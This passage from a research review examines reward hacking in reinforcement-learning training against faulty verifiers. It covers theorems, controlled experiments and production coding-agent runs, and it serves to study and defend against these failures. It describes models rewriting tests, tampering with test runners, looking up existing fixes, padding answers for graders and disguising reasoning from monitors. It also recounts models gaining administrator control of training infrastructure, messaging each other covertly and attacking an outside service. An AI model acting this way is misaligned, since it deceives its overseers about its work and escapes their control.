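An engineer watching that run would have seen the pass rate climb to 99.4% and no other sign of a problem. Moya and colleagues prove that more detailed logs would not have helped unless they contained other information about correctness.

Two designers could use the three Fibonacci tests from the start of this report, one wanting Fibonacci numbers and the other wanting the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. If they start from the same model and random seed, their runs have identical rollouts, rewards, gradients and parameters. Each designer's correct program is, for the other designer, a wrong program that the tests accept.

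Three limits follow from this kind of swap, for methods that use only the training record:

- *Detection (Proposition 4.1).* The record is the same whether every accepted response is correct or some are wrong, so an alarm goes off equally often in both cases.
- *Identification (Proposition 4.2).* Even if a monitor knows that accepted errors exist, for any accepted response there is some possible truth under which it mislabels that response at least half the time.
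- *Selective control (Proposition 4.3).* No adjustment to training can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer correct responses. An update that helps one designer harms the other.

These are worst-case results over every notion of correctness consistent with the verifier's decisions. A monitor that can use the meaning of "Fibonacci" can rule out the second designer's goal, so the proofs no longer apply. Reviewers who read the code use this kind of outside knowledge.

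A KL penalty adds none, so it cannot give the guarantee either. But under gradient flow from the reference model, it limits the change in the probability of an accepted error to at most √((1 − p₀)/(2β)), where p₀ is the starting acceptance rate. A bound of 1 or more rules nothing out, so with p₀ = 0.4 the limit is useful only if β is above 0.3.

### Correcting training with audits

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues *audit* some accepted responses by checking whether each is actually correct. They use the audits to estimate the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest, then push the parameters the opposite way.

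A plain push of this kind can also make correct responses less likely, because correct responses and errors share parameters. The method therefore first removes any part of the push that would change the acceptance rate. This rate is the probability of a correct response plus the probability of an accepted error, so if the remaining push makes accepted errors less likely, it must make correct responses more likely by the same amount.

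Theorem 5.1 guarantees that the hacked share falls and correctness rises whenever the correction outweighs the pressure towards errors. It assumes that the probabilities change smoothly, that correct responses and accepted errors both remain possible, and that the audits cover every accepted error the policy produces. If the correction also stays strong enough relative to the hacked share, the share has an upper bound throughout the run.

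In the language-model test, auditing every accepted response raised correctness to 97.2%. Auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2% and required an average of only 72 labels per run. The simpler push, without the adjustment for acceptance, reached slightly higher correctness in both cases (98.4% and 96.1%) but took longer.

Seventy-two labels is very few, but this task was easy to audit. The labels were exact and took no effort to obtain, and nearly all the errors came from one trick. For a software patch, each label might require an expert's time or a much larger test suite. If the auditor misses the same errors as the verifier, the correction cannot account for them.

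### A threshold for random errors

Theories of random verifier error are more optimistic. Rad and colleagues describe a verifier by the difference

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate,

where the true-positive rate is the chance that it accepts a correct response and the false-positive rate is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. It is the factor by which random errors shrink the gap in expected reward in Cai and colleagues' formula, 0.7 in the earlier example.

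In the simplest version of the model, with one correct approach and one wrong one, the probability w of a wrong answer under GRPO changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome:

- If J is above zero, wrong answers die out.
- If J is zero, training has no preferred direction and the policy only drifts.
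- If J is below zero, wrong answers take over.

Above the threshold, noise slows training but does not change where it ends up. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. Their experiments with randomly corrupted rewards on Python tasks showed the predicted change at J = 0. The result holds only if correct answers sometimes appear.

Real test suites nearly always have a J above zero, since they accept correct programs more often than wrong ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* puts weak but genuine suites in this category and finds no increase in accepted errors when training on them, though it warns that average rates are too coarse for judging a reward.

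The threshold does not cover systematic errors because their rates can change during training, as Egashira and colleagues point out. In the earlier "Certainly" example, J starts at 0.99 and falls towards zero as the policy learns the word. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that when the rates change, their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

A positive J can give little protection, as in Moya and colleagues' language-model experiment. The verifier accepted every correct answer and, before GRPO, 56% of wrong ones, so J was 0.44. By the end of training J was 0.006, still positive, but correctness had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. Whether the reward favours a correct response over a given exploit depends on how likely each is to pass. A wrong answer that always passes scores at least as well as a correct one, however many other wrong answers the verifier catches. The reward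 then doesn't favour the correct response, and the outcome depends on starting frequencies, shared parameters and chance.

### How strong an optimiser these results need

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, complete optimisation leads to harm whatever path the optimiser takes. With a pass/fail verifier that accepts all correct responses, a policy completely optimised without a penalty may always be correct or never be correct. The most reassuring result in this section assumes a small KL penalty and a perfect optimiser. On a single prompt, then, an optimiser's imperfections can cause harm that its strength alone would not.

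In Moya and colleagues' propositions, the hacked share can begin to grow on the first update, at any acceptance rate, without a strong optimiser or a scarce resource. The propositions assume infinitely small steps along an exact gradient, a fixed set of prompts and a verifier that nobody repairs. Rad and colleagues also assume small steps, and the final outcomes they describe are limits that training approaches but never reaches.

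The strength of RLVR still matters in two ways. Recipes that drop the KL penalty remove the only term in the objective that favours keeping accepted responses in their original proportions. Longer runs also give any drift towards errors more time to accumulate. Stopping early would have helped in the simulated run that began with a hacked share of 0.3, where correctness rose before it fell. In the run that began at 0.5, correctness fell from the start, so it would have been best not to train at all.

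## Controlled training experiments with faulty verifiers

In Moya and colleagues' language-model test, training against a partial check almost eliminated correct answers, but the team had first taught the model the exploit. Six other studies from 2026 vary the starting point and the kind of error. In each, researchers trained a model on an imperfect check and scored the results with a better one not used in training. The outcomes range from no measurable harm to the complete loss of a skill.

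### Errors planted in an arithmetic verifier

Egashira and colleagues chose sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can check the answers exactly. They then deliberately added errors to the verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with the DAPO algorithm, using 64 new questions per step and four rollouts per question. They list no KL penalty in their settings. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly on a single attempt.

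| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common maths format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
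| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mainly slowed training, as the theory predicts. When the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, however, the model had not fully caught up after 500 steps. Consistently rejecting one format did almost no harm because the models switched to another. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both then improved at the sums.

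Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. With the 10% tolerance, the verifier accepted nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, which left almost no training signal, and the policy stopped improving. Egashira and colleagues call this outcome a *plateau* and the "python" outcome a *collapse*.

Correctness ended higher than it began, so a plateau is not reward hacking in the sense used here. The plateau also conflicts with the conclusion of the incomplete-proxy theorem, because the policy came close to maximising the proxy reward while the true objective stayed well above its starting value. The true objective stayed there because the reward could go no higher. Some of the improvement may be superficial, however, since the Qwen base model already scores 53.3% when it samples at a lower temperature, which makes its word choices less random. The model may therefore have learned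 little arithmetic from the "Certainly" run.

### Why one word stalls training and another ruins it

Either word guarantees a pass, and a response can contain either one and still give the correct sum. The policies learned each word together with a way of responding. With "Certainly", the model opened with the word and then worked through the sum step by step, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote Python-like code and made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054, but the right answer is 79.637.

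Once every rollout contains the trigger, training has nothing more to reinforce. The policy is then about as accurate as the style of response that came with the trigger. Step-by-step working is fairly accurate, but invented program output is almost never right.

Egashira and colleagues measure this association with the *conditional advantage* of a pattern. They calculate the advantage that each response would get from a perfect verifier, then average it over the responses that contain the pattern. If one response in a group of four is correct, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The conditional advantage of a phrase is then +1.73 if it appears only in the correct response, −0.58 if it appears only in wrong responses, and +0.58 if it appears in the correct response and one wrong one.

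The team then trained OLMo about 60 more times, for up to 300 steps, with a different three-token phrase as the trigger each time. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of responses containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
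| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Training plateaued when the verifier rewarded phrases that tend to appear in correct work. It collapsed when the verifier rewarded a phrase that tends to appear in bad work, if that phrase was common at the start. In the last run, the model repeated its instructions over and over instead of answering. When such a phrase was rarer at the start, correct answers without it earned enough reward to displace it, and the flaw in the verifier did no harm.

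These results explain why a verifier's initial error rate poorly predicts the outcome of training. The phrases "To the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common at first, so the verifier accepted a similar share of wrong answers in both runs. Yet one model finished at 68% and the other at 2%. Another test halved the tolerance by accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer. This verifier made fewer errors than the original but produced worse results, especially for OLMo, perhaps because it taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

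The outcome also depends on the model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier that ruined the other two models did not harm it.

How reliably the exploit was rewarded also affected training. When "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, training was slow but did not end in collapse. The Qwen run initially moved towards collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policies did not exploit the word. This fits the earlier argument that an exploit persists only if it passes at least as often as correct work. A trick that passes 80% of the time raises the reward of a model that gets only a fifth of its sums right, but lowers it once the model can solve more than 80% correctly.

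The incomplete-proxy theorem assumes that the proxy competes with something the designer values. The arithmetic task itself creates no conflict between writing the word "python" and giving a correct sum. The conflict came from habits the models already had, yet it was enough to eliminate almost all correct answers. The main results held across three random seeds, and a 250-step run on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model followed the same pattern. But the researchers designed the triggers themselves, and every trigger worked on every question.

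### The errors in an ordinary test suite

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* studies naturally occurring verifier errors. It compares two sets of training runs on the same 250 MBPP programming tasks. In one set, the model was rewarded for passing MBPP's few original tests, and in the other for passing the many extra tests in its extended version. Both sets used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and GRPO with eight rollouts per group, no KL penalty and 400 steps. Each set had five runs with different random seeds, and the author registered the main analyses in advance.

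The models trained on the harder tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher on 292 held-out tasks, which were graded with extra tests. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit the author had set for calling the effect small. The weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward on the training tasks, which inflated the reward curve, but they did not measurably reduce ability.

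Performance on new tasks rose even though the verifier was real and visibly imperfect and no penalty constrained the policy. This result is the strongest evidence against a simple reading of the claim that the theorems fit RLVR.

The result is less decisive because the improvement was small. Both sets of models gained between 2.3 and 2.9 points on the new MBPP tasks and about 1.6 on a second benchmark, or roughly 2 points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. The experiment therefore rules out a fall in ability, but the weak tests could still have reduced the small gain by a fair amount.

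About 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Using written rules for each task, the author classified all 2,821 such programs from the Qwen runs and found that 47.57% were actually wrong (confidence interval 36% to 61%), or about 7% of accepted programs. The rest failed for other reasons, such as a faulty extra test, an input that the task did not allow or a time limit. The 47.57% estimate was initially 69% and fell as the rules improved, which shows how easily a second test suite can overstate the share of hacked programs.

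The proportion of accepted programs that failed the extra tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. In repeats of the experiment, the proportion was similarly flat for a Llama model and fell slightly for a DeepSeek model. Further runs of 800 steps on these two models, with three seeds for each set of tests, also showed no growth. The evidence is firmer for the DeepSeek model, because a rise of four points would probably have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

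### Selection or learned exploitation

A faulty verifier can reward wrong programs in two ways. In *selection*, the verifier accepts kinds of wrong programs that the model already wrote before training. In *learned exploitation*, training makes such programs more common or leads the model to write new ones. Both raise the reward above the true score, but only learned exploitation makes the model worse.

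Several findings in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* point to selection. The errors were about as common at the start of training as at the end. On the task that produced the most persistent genuine errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and none of the accepted errors showed signs of deliberate cheating. The author sampled programs from the three untrained models on 11 tasks with persistent errors. On nine of those tasks, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted errors as among the trained models'.

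The training signal sometimes favoured errors. In 12% to 14% of the groups that contained a passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to programs that were at least suspect. One likely reason errors did not increase is that the wrong programs had little in common, so reinforcing a mistake on one task does little to spread a different mistake on another. Training also rewarded correct programs in most groups.

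The amount of training helps to show how far this result might extend. Accepted errors made up 8.82% of all rollouts in the five Qwen runs, which implies about 6,400 rollouts per run, or 26 per task. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used about the same number per question, so a mistake that works on only one task had about as many chances to be reinforced in each Qwen run as in DeepSeek's. For a trick that works on every task, the total number of rollouts matters, and DeepSeek's run had about 800 times as many as each Qwen run.

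The author makes no claims beyond models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short programs and runs of this length. Within those limits, selection has the practical advantage that the problem can be detected before training. The author drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted which tasks would reward errors during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the tasks it flagged, 46% of accepted programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the others.

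### One trick for every problem

Other tasks offer the general shortcut that MBPP seems to lack. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles about trains. The model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must find a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A simple verifier checks only that the rule gives every train the right label, so a model can pass by listing the labels one by one ("train 0 is eastbound") without finding any rule.

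The team built a stricter verifier that renames the trains before it tests the answer, so a real rule still works but a list of names fails. They then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO with the standard Olmo 3 recipe for about 500 steps, one on each verifier.

In the run with the simple verifier, the simple and strict scores rose together for about 250 steps. The simple score then kept climbing while the strict score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. A run stopped at step 200 would not have shown this gap. As in the "Certainly" experiment, the true score, here the strict one, stalled instead of falling. The run with the strict verifier showed almost no gap.

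Comparisons between released models suggest that more training and more computation both increase the use of this shortcut, though this is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison. Olmo 3 32B never used the shortcut in 1,000 puzzles, but Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, used it 13 times. GPT-5 mini never used it at low reasoning effort, but used it 32 times at medium and more than 80 times at high. Across all models, 458 of the 498 shortcuts were on the harder half of the puzzles. Models trained without RLVR never used it, but they differ from the others in many ways, and OpenAI has not published how it trained the GPT-5 models. The controlled comparison covers only one kind of puzzle and one 7-billion-parameter model.

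In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied where such shortcuts come from. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returns one file with its solution and another with the test. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The reward depends on whether the returned test passes, while a separate check against the original puzzle measures whether the model solved it.

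The team trained eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, making five passes over 4,000 puzzles. Their settings list no KL coefficient. Two models learned to cheat through a loophole. The other six got better at the puzzles, although the same loophole was open to them throughout.

The team then fine-tuned the six resistant models before reinforcement learning, as is common practice. The training data was about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. The team kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% (fewer than 200) that passed by cheating. After fine-tuning, the models still cheated almost none of the time. During reinforcement learning, however, cheating by Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90%, and their true success rates fell. Llama 3.1 8B, which was fine-tuned in the same way, hardly cheated at all.

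The examples affected how the model cheated as well as how often. When the prepared Qwen2.5-7B model cheated, it rewrote the test almost every time. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without examples, always changed the target instead.

With the cheating examples removed, the same training on Qwen2.5-7B kept cheating near zero and reached about 78% true success, the best result in any condition. The verifier was just as faulty and the optimiser just as strong, so the difference came from what the model had seen before reinforcement learning. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same environment with cheating in 10% of the example solutions, and the model again quickly learned to exploit the test under ordinary RLVR. Adding a second reward for resembling the examples kept cheating low and gave results nearly as good as training on the true score, even though some of the examples cheated.

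These results make it harder to distinguish selection from learned exploitation. The fine-tuned models could already cheat before reinforcement learning, but they did it so rarely that an evaluation at that point would have found almost no cases. Training then made cheating their main strategy. An error that is already present but rare before training can therefore become common.

The effect also appeared on other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the share of passing solutions that exploited the visible tests rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B over the whole process. These solutions used a different trick, such as returning the expected values directly. A language model identified the cases and showed moderate to substantial agreement with human reviewers. The setting makes cheating unusually easy, since the model has to return the test file and is told in the prompt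 that only a passing test earns reward.

### Graders that reward saying more

Test suites give a fixed reward for passing, but a rubric score can keep rising as a response meets more criteria. The medical runs mentioned earlier, with a weak and a strong judge, are from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions for about 475 steps, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.01. GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one, and a panel of three more capable models checked the results.

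Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the grader had just started to credit and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

| Grader | Medical, first check | Medical, later | Science, first check | Science, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% | 65% | 63% | 75% |
| Strong | 15–21% throughout | no upward trend | 19–28% throughout | no upward trend |

With the weak grader, a growing share of the apparent progress was false. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With the strong grader, they held up until the end of training. The rise and fall with the weak grader resembles the curves that Gao and colleagues found for learned reward models, and it happened despite the KL penalty. False credit grew in the same way for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so greater capability did not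 prevent it.

The rubrics themselves were a second problem, which better grading did not solve. About 90% of their weight rewarded responses for including something, and about 9% for being accurate or leaving something out. After training with the strong grader, medical responses were 2.8 times as long. Judges who compared them without a rubric, on a seven-point scale, rated them 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The overall rating fell by about one point.

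This study comes closest of the six to the conditions of the incomplete-proxy theorem. The final model met only 42.5% of the criteria for including something, so the score still had plenty of room to rise. The rubrics gave little weight to conciseness, which competes directly with completeness. The loss was moderate, but the run stopped far short of complete optimisation. The team trained only one model per setting, and the evidence linking the rubrics' structure to the decline is correlational.

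Arunkumar and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off in a task where they could calculate the true score exactly. A small program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the target website, and the model must name the features that caused the decision. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could work out which features mattered. The true score rewards naming those features and penalises naming any others.

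The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained for 150 steps with a simple form of GRPO, eight rollouts per step and no listed KL penalty. The true score was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two results, they come from two random seeds.

| Verifier | Final true score |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
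| Checks only whether the relevant features are named | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision (pass/fail) | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time, at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses a version of the program with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |

The verifiers in the second and third rows do not penalise irrelevant features, so the policy learned to name more of them. In one example it named eight when three were enough. Naming extra features can lower the true score only so far here, because the neglected attribute, precision, has a lower bound. If three features matter, naming all ten still gives a true score of about 0.46.

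The pass/fail verifier was the worst at judging explanations, and it identified the better of two no more reliably than chance. It did less harm than the second verifier because nearly every rollout passed, which left 137 of the 150 steps with no training signal. The verifier with the missing rule often gave the wrong score but nearly always ranked explanations correctly, and it did no clear harm.

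Random misreading did more damage here than random errors did in arithmetic. With ten features and a 15% chance of misreading each, about 80% of rollouts had at least one feature misread. Training can tolerate some random error, but performance can still fall in a short run if nearly every score is wrong.

Arunkumar and colleagues tried to predict how much damage a verifier would do from how often it preferred the worse explanation and how many steps carried a training signal. For a given amount of misranking, verifiers that scored explanations too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too harshly. When they repeated the experiments with different software and models, the second verifier did harm in all ten runs, and the harm was clear in seven. But the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally, and none of their explanations accounted for the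 difference. A check before training therefore seems better at identifying dangerous verifiers than at predicting how much damage they will do.

### What separates harm from no harm

| Study | Model size | KL penalty | Length | When trouble appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | 1.7B and 7B | None listed | 500 steps | By about step 50 with the 10% tolerance |
| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | 1B to 1.5B | None | 400 and 800 steps | Not detected |
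| Helff and colleagues | 7B | Olmo 3 default | About 500 steps | About step 250 |
| Khalifa and colleagues | 3B to 8B | None listed | Five passes over 4,000 puzzles | Within 100 steps, after cheating examples |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7B to 32B | 0.01 | About 475 steps | After step 200 on HealthBench |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | 4B | None listed | 150 steps | Within the first 50 steps |

All six studies include a verifier with systematic errors, but only five found clear harm, so systematic error is not enough by itself to cause it. It is also not necessary, because heavy random misreading caused losses too. Systematic error matters because a policy can exploit it, whereas it cannot exploit random error.

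The next condition is how easily the model finds the error during training. Padding an explanation took 1,200 rollouts to learn, fewer than a fifth of the number in each MBPP run that showed no growth, so the amount of optimisation cannot explain the difference. Padding is a small change to what the model already does and is rewarded on every prompt, whereas the MBPP errors were scattered and had to be found again on each task. Fine-tuning on a few cheating examples had such a large effect because it made a general trick easier to find.

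How much an exploit conflicts with the task determines how bad the outcome is. A policy can say "Certainly" and still do the sum, so correctness stalled. Inventing a program's output replaces the calculation, and rewriting a test replaces solving the puzzle, so correctness fell in those runs. In the incomplete-proxy theorem, the conflict comes from a limited resource, and the rubric and padding experiments come close to that. In the other experiments, the conflict came from which behaviours the model had learned to associate, which the theorem does not describe.

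Run length matters most when a shortcut exists but takes time to find. The train puzzles looked safe for 250 steps, and the weak medical grader was still producing real gains at step 200. For the MBPP errors, doubling the run length made no detectable difference. Short experiments are least informative about general tricks that are rare at the start of training. All six experiments are also much smaller than the production runs in the next section.

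## Test exploitation in large-scale training

Controlled experiments with small models show how a faulty verifier can spoil training, but not how often this happens when a company trains a coding agent on real software tasks. *The Verification Horizon* describes two runs in which the Qwen Team measured this. In one, the agent's pass rate stayed high while the share of tasks it solved legitimately fell sharply late in training.

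### Two runs of a coding agent

The tasks came from GitHub pull requests, which are changes that programmers submit to a project. For each one, an automated pipeline separated the tests from the fix, restored the project to its state before the fix, and built an environment for the agent to work in.

To keep the agent from finding the original fix, the team deleted later changes from each project's history and turned off network access for tasks that did not need it. It then ran an automated review of rollouts by Qwen-Turbo, an internal model, on the training tasks.

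| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

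Retrieving a solution was the only behaviour with a pass rate well above average. The team takes the low pass rates for tampering as a sign that its precautions had made known loopholes less rewarding. That may be too optimistic, because agents may tamper mostly when a task is too hard for them. Algorithms such as GRPO compare only rollouts for the same task, so if honest attempts at a task pass 10% of the time and tampering passes 40%, training reinforces tampering on that task, even though 40% is far below the overall average.

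In the second run, the team added a monitor that checked each rollout's commands, network requests, file edits and final patch against a list of patterns, such as searching for the original pull request or opening a page that shows the merged fix. The training program penalised any rollout that matched a pattern. After each stretch of training, a reviewing model inspected recent rollouts, especially those that had passed the tests or set off the monitor, and the team added any recurring new trick to the list.

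The team tested both models on three versions of SWE-bench. A *clean* pass is a patch that passes the tests without triggering the monitor, and a *hacked* pass is one that passes but triggers it. The clean and hacked pass rates add up to the ordinary pass rate.

| Benchmark | All passes, no monitor | Clean passes, no monitor | All passes, monitor | Clean passes, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
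| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |

On average, 28.57% of attempts were hacked passes without the monitor, compared with 0.56% with it. The clean rate was 40.22% without the monitor and 60.53% with it. The unmonitored model still had the higher ordinary pass rate, by almost eight points, so a team choosing between the two models by pass rate would have picked the one that used shortcuts for about 42% of its passes. If the designers want clean passes, these two models are the kind of pair that makes a reward hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

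### What a clean pass leaves open

"Clean" means only that the team's own monitor did not flag the patch. The patch may still fail on inputs the tests don't cover, and a flagged patch may be correct.

The Qwen Team treats those thin tests as a separate problem. Before training, an AI judge explores each task and decides whether the instructions are clear and the tests match them. It found tests that checked something unrelated to the description, and others that required the agent to reproduce a typo from the original code. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of the three SWE-bench versions and made little difference on the third. Neither the task filter nor the behaviour monitor checks whether a patch is correct, so a clean rate of 60.53% is not an estimate of how many patches are correct. In METR's earlier review, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches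 that passed SWE-bench tests.

The fall in the clean rate also does not show that the unmonitored model had become worse at programming. It set off the monitor in 37.76% of attempts and passed about 65% of the rest, slightly more than the monitored model's 61%. The comparison overstates the unmonitored model's ability if it used shortcuts mainly on the hardest tasks, but it suggests that much of the fall came from the model looking up fixes it could sometimes have written itself. The fall would still matter to a developer, because new bugs have no published fix to look up.

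The monitored run has a different weakness, because the team scored the result with the same monitor it had trained the model against. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) warns that penalising the hacks a monitor catches also encourages hacks that it misses. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this happening in work at OpenAI, where models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning disguised that reasoning and kept cheating.

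The drop in the ordinary pass rate is some evidence that Qwen-Turbo stopped using shortcuts, because a model that had only learned to hide them should have kept its pass rate. Updating the list of patterns also makes shortcuts harder to hide. An independent audit of clean passes would be stronger evidence.

The unmonitored run partly matches the incomplete-proxy theorem's prediction. The use of legitimate methods, which the tests do not measure, declined under optimisation, but not to its lowest possible value, since more than 60% of attempts still set off no alarm.

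### Exploits found in other training runs

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone with email, contacts, a calendar and other apps. Its verifier checks every action that changes something against a reference list. It requires exact matches for details such as an email's identifier, and uses a language model to judge free text such as the body of a message.

When the team at Meta used this verifier as a reward for reinforcement learning, the policy learned to exploit it on search tasks. A typical search task is to find the city where most of the user's friends live. The verifier checks only the final answer to the user, so the reward depends heavily on the language model judge. The policy began to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code. In one example, the task was to name the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. The policy sent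 a long string of nested conditional statements that contained no answer, and the judge accepted it.

Adding a check on the style of the message stopped the exploit in later experiments. Froger and colleagues don't report how often the exploit had occurred or how much it reduced real performance.

The verifier was tested on 450 human-labelled rollouts from models running the benchmark, not from a policy trained against it. By the usual measure, it looks very reliable: 99% of the rollouts it accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a language model that judged the whole rollout alone. The exploit worked on the language model inside a nominally verifiable reward. DeepSeek had kept learned graders out of its reasoning training partly because it feared such exploits.

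The Qwen Team saw a similar problem when it trained models to build web pages. When judges read the code and looked at screenshots, the policy learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer styling and script code. A judge that clicked buttons and filled in forms in a browser avoided this problem and produced better test results.

Purely learned rewards have failed in production too. According to Rogero, OpenAI trained a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on that reward mentioned such creatures more often. OpenAI then used some of their responses to train other models, which spread the behaviour. The harm was slight, but the case shows that a reward can have an exploitable error without a test suite or a long reasoning run.

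Rogero recounts a more serious case, which Wallace and Dalton presented at a 2026 conference. OpenAI models exploited part of their training infrastructure, an internal software management system, for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in early July. The company removed the models' access, repaired the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests.

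Rogero concludes that training had reinforced cooperative searching for exploits. This is plausible, but the account includes no reward data or comparison run to test it. The account does show that a sandbox can fail to limit the possible loss during training as well as in evaluations.

### Models before and after reasoning training

Reports of individual exploits can't show whether reinforcement learning made exploits more common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) addresses this by testing pairs of models, one from before reasoning training and one from after. *Specification gaming* here means behaviour that scores well but that the developers or users did not intend.

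The study uses eight settings in which a model can game the task. In the programming tasks, one test passes only if the code returns a wrong answer, and the model sees the test results after each of three attempts. A model that passes every test must have written code to satisfy the faulty one. In a data-entry task, one file of instructions is empty, and the model games the task if it invents an answer instead of reporting the problem. Other settings involve no programming. In one, a sales agent can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

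| Model before | Model after | Relative increase in gaming |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | 56% |
| OLMo 3 32B Think SFT | OLMo 3 32B Think | 32% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral 1.2 | Between 56% and 170% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | QwQ-32B | Between 56% and 170% |

In all four pairs, the later model gamed its task more often than the earlier one. The largest increase was 170%, or 2.7 times the earlier rate. Averaged across models, the rate rose in seven of the eight settings. It roughly quadrupled on coding tasks (up 301%) and rose by 43% on the others. The later models had all trained with verifiable rewards on maths and coding problems, so the rate rose most on tasks close to those used in training.

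Testing both members of a pair on identical tasks removes many differences between developers and between original models, but it does not isolate RLVR, because some of the later models also trained against learned reward models. In the OLMo pair, both models already reasoned in writing, so learning to do so cannot explain the difference. But the earlier OLMo model had imitated responses from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 and may have picked up some of their habits, and the later one also trained directly on preference data.

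Ability is another confound, because some earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. An increase in cheating may therefore reflect a new ability to carry out exploits rather than a stronger tendency to choose them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also can't tell whether the models had practised exploits in training or had only acquired a style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to notice.

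They tested the effect of reasoning separately by varying how much finished models could reason. Every model gamed its tasks more often at high effort than at low, but in three of six cases the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and each model had at least one setting where the rate fell. Two Claude models gamed their tasks at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it. More reasoning alone therefore seems unlikely to explain increases as large as those in the table.

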